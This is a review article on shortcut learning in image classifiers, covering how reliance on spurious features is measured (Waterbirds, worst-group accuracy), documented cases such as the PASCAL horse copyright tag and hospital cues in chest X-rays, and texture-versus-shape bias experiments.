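# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in image models: what the research found and how it frames the problem

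## What a shortcut is and how reliance on it is measured

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails where the intended rule would still work. The standard examples come from image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled pictures to label new ones. A training algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network until its answers match the labels, and the developers often learn only later which property of the pictures those answers depend on. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network that detects grass will label most of them correctly but fail on a cow on a beach.

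Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a small three-layer network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training set was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position no longer predicted shape. It had learned to use position, although it could have used shape, which was visible in every training picture and is what people normally go by.

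Shape is the core feature in this task, the property of the input that the developers intend the model to use. Position is a shortcut feature, another property that predicts the label in the training data. Many papers call this a "spurious feature".

### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues locate the position rule by drawing four sets of decision rules, each inside the one before it:

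1. All possible rules, most of them useless. "Answer star whenever the picture contains a white pixel" fails at once, because moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that give the right answers on the training set. Some of these overfit: they are right about the training pictures and wrong about new pictures of exactly the same kind.
3. Rules that also give the right answers on new pictures from the same source. For stars and moons there are at least three of them: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
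4. The intended rule, which goes on working when a star turns up in a new place or at a new size.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on new images from the same source as the training data but fails on images that differ systematically from that data. Papers call the first kind of data in-distribution (or "i.i.d.") and the second out-of-distribution.

Nothing in the training set marks shape as the right answer, and Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder". Out-of-distribution tests are also limited, because each exposes only the shortcuts that its particular change disrupts. Randomising the size of the objects, for example, would defeat the rule that counts white pixels but not the position rule, so a network that passes one such test may still fail another.

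Why can't an ordinary test set settle the matter? Take two rules, f and g, and pictures x from a single source. Wherever the rules give the same answer, they are right together or wrong together. Their accuracies can therefore differ by no more than the share of pictures on which they disagree:

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)]

For shape and position in the toy example, that share is zero, so a test set a thousand times larger would not help. The training data leaves the same ambiguity. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of ambiguity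 underspecification.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method choose one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. It includes the design of the network. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, with a separate weight for each position in the picture. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the design of a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole picture, would have prevented it from taking the position shortcut.

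Simplicity bias, a much-discussed inductive bias, is the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest feature that predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input, regardless of how well it predicts the label. Shape and position were both perfectly predictive for stars and moons, so in these terms availability must explain why the model relied on position.

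### Conflict examples and the two-by-two table

To test which of two rules a network uses, a tester needs conflict examples, which are inputs where the core feature and the shortcut feature indicate different labels. One example is a star in a corner where only moons appeared during training. The shape rule gives "star" and the position rule gives "moon", so the network's answer helps show which rule it uses. Ordinary test pictures don't show this because both rules give the same label.

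With two labels and two values of the shortcut feature, every picture falls into one of four groups. The best-known dataset with this layout is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of the photographs in one collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) carry the label "waterbird", and every other species counts as a landbird. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, the land scenes bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. The counts are:

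| Training pictures | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (features agree) | 184 (conflict) |
| Waterbird | 56 (conflict) | 1,057 (features agree) |

These counts appear in the literature in two incompatible arrangements. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four numbers but assigns 3,498 to waterbirds on water and 56 to landbirds on water, which makes waterbirds the larger class. A table in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same swap. The original paper does not print all four counts, but it gives the total as 4,795 and identifies the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land, which rules out the swapped version. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on a method for removing shortcuts, lists all four counts as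 shown above.

The swap leaves the 95% correlation intact, which may be why it has persisted. But it misidentifies which group is rarest, and errors concentrate in the rarest group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found the highest test error on waterbirds on land when they trained models large enough to fit every training picture.

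A rule that reads only the background labels the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water correctly, and every other image wrongly. It gets 4,555 of 4,795 images right, or 95.0%, but scores 0% on both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The average gives little sign that the rule ignores the bird. A developer who saw 95% would more likely blame the errors on blurry pictures or odd species.

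Worst-group accuracy is the usual remedy. It is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut feature the model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues write it as an error. With a group g defined as a pair (y, a) of label and shortcut feature,

worst-group error = max over g of Pr[model's answer ≠ y | group g]

and worst-group accuracy is one minus that number. The background rule scores 0%, the intended rule 100%.

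The test set needs a different mix of birds and backgrounds from the training set, because a handful of waterbirds on land would give a very noisy estimate of accuracy for that group. It contains 2,255 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each. A plain average over these 5,794 pictures would give the background rule an accuracy of exactly 50%. Sagawa and colleagues instead compute accuracy in each group and weight the groups by their share of the training set, which brings the background rule back to 95%. Average accuracies on Waterbirds are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which calculation was used.

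### What trained networks score

Real networks fall between the two pure rules. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the training set. Sagawa and colleagues used it to train ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, starting from weights learned from other photographs. After 300 passes through Waterbirds, the network labelled every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on the test set averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% in the worst group. It had evidently fitted the rare training pictures in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

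After a single training pass, the same network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to what the background rule would score. Between one pass and 300, the average changed by 3.5 percentage points and the worst-group accuracy by more than 53, which is an even stronger case for measuring the worst group. Some training methods target that group directly and raise its accuracy much further.

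A low worst-group score does not prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut. A classifier that answered "landbird" to every image would also score 0% in its worst group, but its average would be only 76.8%, and it would fail on waterbirds on water, where the background rule succeeds. Identifying a shortcut therefore requires checking accuracy on all four combinations of bird and background.

The conflict groups might also be hard for reasons unrelated to the correlation. An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues provides a control. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures, and tested all three networks on the usual mixture of birds and backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. Since the network does well when the background carries no information about the label,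 most of the loss at 95% and 100% must come from the correlation. The 100% training set had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, yet the network still classified 38.4% of its worst group correctly, so it did not rely on the background alone. Its earlier training on other photographs probably helped.

Comparisons across papers are less reliable. For standard training of a ResNet-50 on the ordinary 95% version, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% accuracy in the worst group, Kirichenko and colleagues 73.8%, and *ExMap* 76.8%. These papers differ in how long they train, how they choose the final network, and other details, and the spread is as large as some of the improvements reported for new methods. A method's gain over a baseline from the same paper is therefore better evidence of improvement than its distance from a number published elsewhere.

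### Other ways to measure reliance

With only two labels, worst-group accuracy also cannot separate reliance on a shortcut from other errors. In Waterbirds, every error on a conflict example matches the label associated with the background, whether the network followed the background or simply failed to make out the bird. Tasks with more possible outcomes allow a finer measure. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robot-control models that act on a camera image and an instruction in words. In training, each task tends to appear with its own irrelevant visual cue. The test swaps the cues, so that the instruction for task A appears with the cue for task B and vice versa. The paper's "shortcut rate" is the percentage of all these out-of-distribution episodes in which the robot attempts the task associated with the cue. Other failures, such as attempting the right task but dropping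 the object, do not add to the shortcut rate.

Another approach is to remove one feature and measure how well the network classifies images using the other. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares accuracy on pictures that contain only the foreground with accuracy on pictures that contain only the shortcut. For background and colour shortcuts, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) relied mostly on the foreground when the correlation in training was weak, and increasingly on the shortcut as the correlation grew. Both measurements are necessary because a drop in shortcut-only accuracy is not enough to show progress. One of the training objectives in the comparison lowered shortcut-only accuracy in some settings, but foreground-only accuracy often fell too.

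Removing a feature also creates a picture unlike anything in training, and the gap can act as a cue. Kirichenko and colleagues give an example from composite pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. If that half is blacked out, a network that still depends on it may treat the black area as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

All these tests show what the network's answers depend on. They don't show whether the network has also extracted the bird's features but given them little weight. To find out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input and tests whether they contain a given feature. A probe may identify the bird correctly in pictures where the network's own answer follows the background.

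### Two senses of "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal association between two variables. It arises by chance, or because a third variable drives both. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated. The correlation is spurious because altering the tide would not alter the light. It is also stable and quite useful, because a model that predicted tides from peak brightness at night might do reasonably well.

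Machine-learning papers usually call a correlation spurious when the developers did not want the model to use it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious when it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its running example is the bird pictures. If the developers wanted to classify habitats instead of birds, the lake would become the core feature and the bird the shortcut feature. The pictures and the causal relations between birds and lakes would stay the same, so "spurious" cannot mean non-causal here. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found very few that relied on causal definitions; most justify the word on other grounds, such as relevance to the task or harm to people.

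The survey also separates correlations by origin. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfectly representative collection of photographs would contain that correlation, which the survey calls world-induced. A sampling-induced correlation comes from the way people gathered the data, as when every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. Better sampling can remove the link between the signature and the label, but it can remove the link between water and the label only by making the collection less like the world.

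Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, requires a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. This definition suits Waterbirds, where the background misleads on a minority of pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious, as in the stars and moons example, where position predicted the label in every training picture. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. It proposes that one feature is a shortcut with respect to another if the model mistakenly relies on it more, as measured on samples where the two conflict. This ties the definition closely to the test, and a feature cannot be classified until someone has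 named the alternative.

### Two framings

Researchers interpret these measurements in two ways. In the limitation framing, a shortcut is a sign of something the model cannot yet do and that better methods should fix. Geirhos and colleagues use this framing when they open their paper with the "limitations" of deep learning. In the generalisation framing, the choice of shortcut is evidence of how training selects one rule among several that fit the data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* uses this framing when it connects interest in the subject to "how models generalize". Geirhos and colleagues also come close to it when they describe such errors as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction".

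## Case reports: shortcuts found in working systems

Machine-learning researchers often call reliance on a shortcut "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans was picking up his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. The most convincing way to establish a shortcut is still to remove the cue and see the performance fail. Several well-known cases in image classification have been confirmed this way, others have weaker evidence, and the most famous one probably never happened.

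### The tank detector

In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well on pictures held back from training, then failed on a new batch. Someone noticed that all the original tank pictures came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

The writer Gwern collected versions of this story from several decades for the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original report for any of them. Any source a version cites is another retelling. The details also conflict. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the tanks were photographed under cloudy skies, while in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus they were in sunshine. In 2011, Marvin Minsky blamed a difference in film development. The 1992 article, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Detecting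 Tanks*, introduces the story as a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year tells it in nearly the same words without that qualification.

Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall did build a system in the 1960s that recognised tanks in aerial photographs, and they published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their method appears to have reduced each photograph to edges, which discards overall brightness, so the system probably could not have used the weather.

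The weather detail in the tank story seems to come from a question at a talk. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in a 2013 email that about half a century earlier he had heard a speaker present a tank-detecting network. Fredkin suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked. Gwern conjectures that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work and that later tellers turned Fredkin's suggestion into a finding.

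### Huskies and wolves

The classifier that identified wolves by snow was real, but Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) write in *Why Should I Trust You?* that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally". They hand-picked 20 photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of an existing network. On 60 further pictures, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

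Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. Their method, LIME, highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a single prediction. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the ten were wrong: a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that explanations help people spot a shortcut, but very weak evidence of how often classifiers use one.

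The same paper also reports an unplanned shortcut in a text classifier. Trained to sort newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity, the classifier scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. The posts contained headers and author names that indicated the correct label. A second version, trained after people had removed many of these clues, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by the held-out score would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

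### The tag on the horse pictures

The best-documented accidental case in photographs comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 pictures that researchers had used for years. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on it. One was a linear classifier using Fisher vectors, an older method that statistically summarises many small patches of a picture. The other was a deep neural network. They identified horses about equally well, with average precision (a score for ranking horse pictures above the rest) of 80.5% and 81.6% respectively.

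To find out what the answers depended on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, had extended to Fisher vector classifiers. The technique works backwards from the output and divides the classifier's score f(x) among the pixels of the picture. The relevance R_p of all pixels p adds up to the score:

Σ R_p = f(x)

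These values form a heat map when plotted as colours. The map highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag in that corner.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse after they erased the tag, and it classified a sports car in a meadow as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the picture. Erasing the tag barely changed the neural network's output. Because removing and adding the tag both changed the Fisher vector classifier's output, the evidence for this shortcut is about as strong as any in the literature.

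Lapuschkin and colleagues think two differences help explain why the Fisher vector classifier took the shortcut and the neural network didn't. The Fisher vector method describes each region of the picture separately, so a cue that always sits in the same corner gets its own set of inputs. The neural network had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with horse-like categories of its own. Their comparison changes the method and the training data together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

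The neural network had a different shortcut, which was to recognise aeroplanes by the padding around the photograph. It needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled out each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue bands. They had inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye without noticing anything wrong, and they found the shortcut only when they grouped the maps automatically by similarity. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

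Their paper also lists the husky classifier as an example of a model learning an artefact, without mentioning that this was deliberate. Retellings of the cow example have left out even more.

### Wildlife cameras and the cow on the beach

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They trained a network on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those places and on pictures from nine new places. The error rate was 19.1% at the familiar places and 41.0% at the new ones.

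Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.1% at familiar places and 19.6% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, as one would expect if the background was part of the problem, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new places. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so that probably does not explain the difference. Training on all of the available pictures from the familiar places, instead of half, raised accuracy at new places only from 83.0% to 83.4%. These results are strong evidence that the classifier makes more errors when the place changes, but weaker evidence for any particular shortcut, because lighting and camera type also vary between places, and Beery and colleagues did not swap or remove individual cues.

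Beery and colleagues use cows only in their opening illustration, which shows a commercial image tagger's output for three photographs. The tagger gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for an animal on an Alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. In the third photograph, also by the sea, it labeled the animal "mammal" but not "cow". They used no photographs of camels and did not train a network on cows.

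Arjovsky and colleagues added camels to the example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They asked readers to imagine a network that is trained on cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, and then fails on cows on sandy beaches. They called this "a thought experiment" and cited Beery and colleagues. Later papers dropped that label. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents the failure as something that "is found" after training, and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) describes a model that gets confused by cows on sand, again citing Beery and colleagues.

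*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a problem called "cows versus camels", but the data are random numbers. One block of numbers stands for the animal and another for the background. The animal block is multiplied by 0.01 and the background block by 1, which makes the background far more available. The problem is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but it provides no evidence about photographs.

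The closest experiment with real pictures seems to be in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), which trained a ResNet-18 to tell cows from birds. In 90% of the training pictures, the cows were on grass and the birds on water. The network scored 59.9% on test pictures with the backgrounds swapped. The paper concludes from heat maps that the network relied mainly on the background, but the score suggests that it also used other features, since a network using only the background would have mislabelled nearly all of the swapped pictures.

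### Pneumonia and the hospital behind the X-ray

Medical imaging has the most carefully documented cases, partly because hospital images contain many traces of where they were taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

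A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those two sources, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen scan with the disease higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Even the 0.931 overstates how well the network detected pneumonia. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone. The combined score is higher because the network could also use a scan's origin to predict pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia scans in the combined collection came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the scans without pneumonia came from NIH. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 by ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the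 X-rays.

A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital a scan came from, was correct for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. Heat maps for this network often highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. The network did not need the token, however, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The heat maps also do not show that the pneumonia network used the token, because they were made only for the network that identified hospitals.

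The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues trained a network on each of five groups of 20,000 patients. They drew half of each group from each source, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at these two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
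| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed at home, but this gain never carried over to Indiana. Only 39 Indiana scans showed pneumonia, so the differences among the Indiana figures are uncertain. The gap between home and Indiana is statistically significant in all four groups with unequal rates.

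Restricting a model to one hospital would not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers learned about the scanner difference only after inspecting the images by hand.

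### COVID-19

In 2020 many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The groups often took positive scans from one collection and negative scans from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 positive scans from scientific publications and websites and the 112,120 NIH X-rays as negatives. The networks did well on new scans from these collections but lost half of their performance on scans from Spain.

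DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap, but simpler models had it too. The original models still had it when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, which rules out milder Spanish cases as the explanation. Heat maps highlighted the left/right markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. When the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative scans, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted in the direction of the new marker. The shift was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size, a necessary control because any edit to a picture might change the output somewhat.

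The lungs did contain usable evidence. When the researchers trained a generative network to make negative scans look positive, it changed the lungs as a radiologist would expect, along with the markers and borders. The markers may have been more predictive than the lungs, because not every infected patient has visible signs, or they may have been easier to extract from the images. These two explanations are hard to separate using existing datasets.

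The Spanish scans were supposed to be a cleaner source, with positives and negatives from the same region, yet networks trained on them also did badly elsewhere. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the datasets themselves, using networks designed to respond to a single cue. The paper reports usable differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

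A systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Shortcuts that survive a change of hospital

Testing a model at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well in both of their datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a model could use sex as a cue and still pass the test at the other hospital.

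Models can also learn to detect signs of treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model might work at many hospitals but still miss untreated patients, who matter most in an emergency department. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on software for detecting shortcuts, lists chest tubes among the documented shortcuts, along with scanner identity in hip-fracture models.

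Skin-cancer images raise the same concern. A dermatologist may draw on the skin or place a ruler beside a lesion that already looks suspicious, so a network that responds to the ink or the ruler is partly repeating the doctor's judgement. A National Academies reference list on medical shortcuts includes a study on finding and correcting them in skin-cancer models.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer, which should have been impossible. According to the Medical Independent (2025), the AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Neither is high, but both are well above chance. The networks probably relied on other variables, such as differences in X-ray equipment. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray. Age and sex are other candidates,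 since both may show in a knee X-ray and both are related to drinking. In medical research, a score above chance therefore does not establish that the image contains a direct sign of the condition.

### Auditing existing models with synthetic disease

In these studies, researchers mostly trained their own networks. *RoentMod* (2026) audits models built by other groups, including several from the TorchXRayVision collection. The program, also called RoentMod, edits a real chest X-ray to add a chosen disease. The researchers took scans with no abnormal findings, added one disease, and compared each model's predictions before and after. Both images come from the same patient and scanner, so the hospital cannot explain a difference in the predictions.

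Adding one disease also raised the models' scores for others. This suggests the models had learned which diseases tend to occur together and were using one as evidence for another. Some of the effect remained when the researchers trained their own model on edited scans. For instance, adding edema (fluid in the lungs) still raised the model's pneumonia ranking.

Such a rise is not always a mistake, because edema and pneumonia can look alike on an X-ray, and a careful radiologist might also become less sure. The editing program may also add more than the researchers intended. Still, comparing two versions of the same scan is much closer to the Clever Hans test than measuring a drop in accuracy at another hospital, where many things change at once.

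### What heat maps miss

Heat maps first pointed to the horse tag and the COVID-19 markers, but their results need further checks. Zech and colleagues call them "inexact", and a manual check of every category missed the blue bands in the aeroplane pictures. Different techniques can also give different results for the same network. When Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played the video game Breakout, relevance propagation highlighted the tunnel that the network dug through the bricks, but a gradient-based technique gave the tunnel no weight.

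*Mask of Truth* reports experiments that hide parts of medical images and measure how well networks still perform. Performance gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but no such sign in photographs of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose glaucoma. Heat maps could not settle whether the networks used shortcuts in the eye photographs, because they show where a network finds its evidence but not which feature it uses there. A network may focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature. A heat map that highlights the correct region is therefore weaker evidence than one that highlights a suspicious region, which at least shows researchers what part of the image to edit next.

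### How common the problem is

Gwern argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger, because if biased datasets often made deployed systems useless, people could list many real examples instead of repeating a fiction. The argument has some merit, since most of the networks described here kept some ability when the cue disappeared, and the pneumonia model's 0.815 in Indiana is far from useless.

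But counting published cases could overestimate or underestimate the number of shortcuts, because researchers look where they already suspect something and publish the cases they find. The horse tag went unnoticed for years in a widely used benchmark because a model that relied on it scored well.

Estimating how often models rely on shortcuts requires checking many predictions by the same procedure. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects to spurious correlations. This figure excludes pictures that a model labelled correctly for the wrong reason.

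## Tests with altered pictures: texture, shape and background

Moving a classifier to another hospital changes many things at once. Researchers can instead edit pictures to change one property, such as an object's texture or the scene behind it, and leave the rest roughly the same. If the classifier's answers change, they depended on that property, unless the edit also damaged something else. Most disputes about these tests are about whether the edit caused such damage.

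### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Researchers long assumed that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Some results did not fit. Networks could still classify pictures with a scrambled layout, for example, but did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape and lose its texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the assumption with conflict examples in which the shape of an object indicates one category and its texture another. CNN is short for convolutional neural network. The experiment had five steps:

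1. The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals these were usually close-ups of skin or fur, and for bottles a picture of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the experiment classified correctly.
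2. They merged objects with textures by style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. This produced 1,280 pictures. In 80 of them the shape and texture came from the same category, so the analysis left those out.
3. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture, and said that there was no right or wrong answer.
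4. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. The researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 categories onto the 16.
5. For people and networks alike, they counted the answers that matched the shape and the answers that matched the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
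| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The formula ignores answers that match neither category, which are common. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their own ResNet-50 on the same pictures. The model chose the shape category for 11.7% of them and the texture category for 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither. Its shape bias of 19.5% is calculated from only the remaining 60%.

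Geirhos and colleagues first removed the texture entirely, using black silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had never seen anything like a line drawing in training, which alone might explain the failure. Style transfer keeps the pictures closer to ordinary photographs.

The researchers also ran three controls. In the first, they told people to ignore the texture and click on the shape category, and the results were almost the same as with the neutral instructions. In the second, they told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture category, but people still showed a substantial shape bias. In the third, they cut textures to the outline of an object and put them on a white background. The networks' texture bias was less pronounced on these pictures, which Geirhos and colleagues consider harder to interpret. This result is relevant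 to an objection discussed later.

Geirhos et al. (2019) attributed the texture bias to the training data. A network that can see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, so small local patterns are enough to classify many ImageNet pictures. They argued that if textures are sufficient, a network has little reason to learn much else. They therefore repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same network trained on the originals.

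### What the training recipe contributes

Most developers train a network on random pieces of photographs, each covering 8% to 100% of the original's area and enlarged to the standard size. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this encourages networks to rely on texture, because a small piece of a dog still shows fur but rarely its outline. When they always used the centre of the picture instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

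They then added other alterations to the training pictures, one on top of another:

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Random noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
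| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the higher ratio does not come only from a drop in texture answers. But accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 5.5 percentage points.

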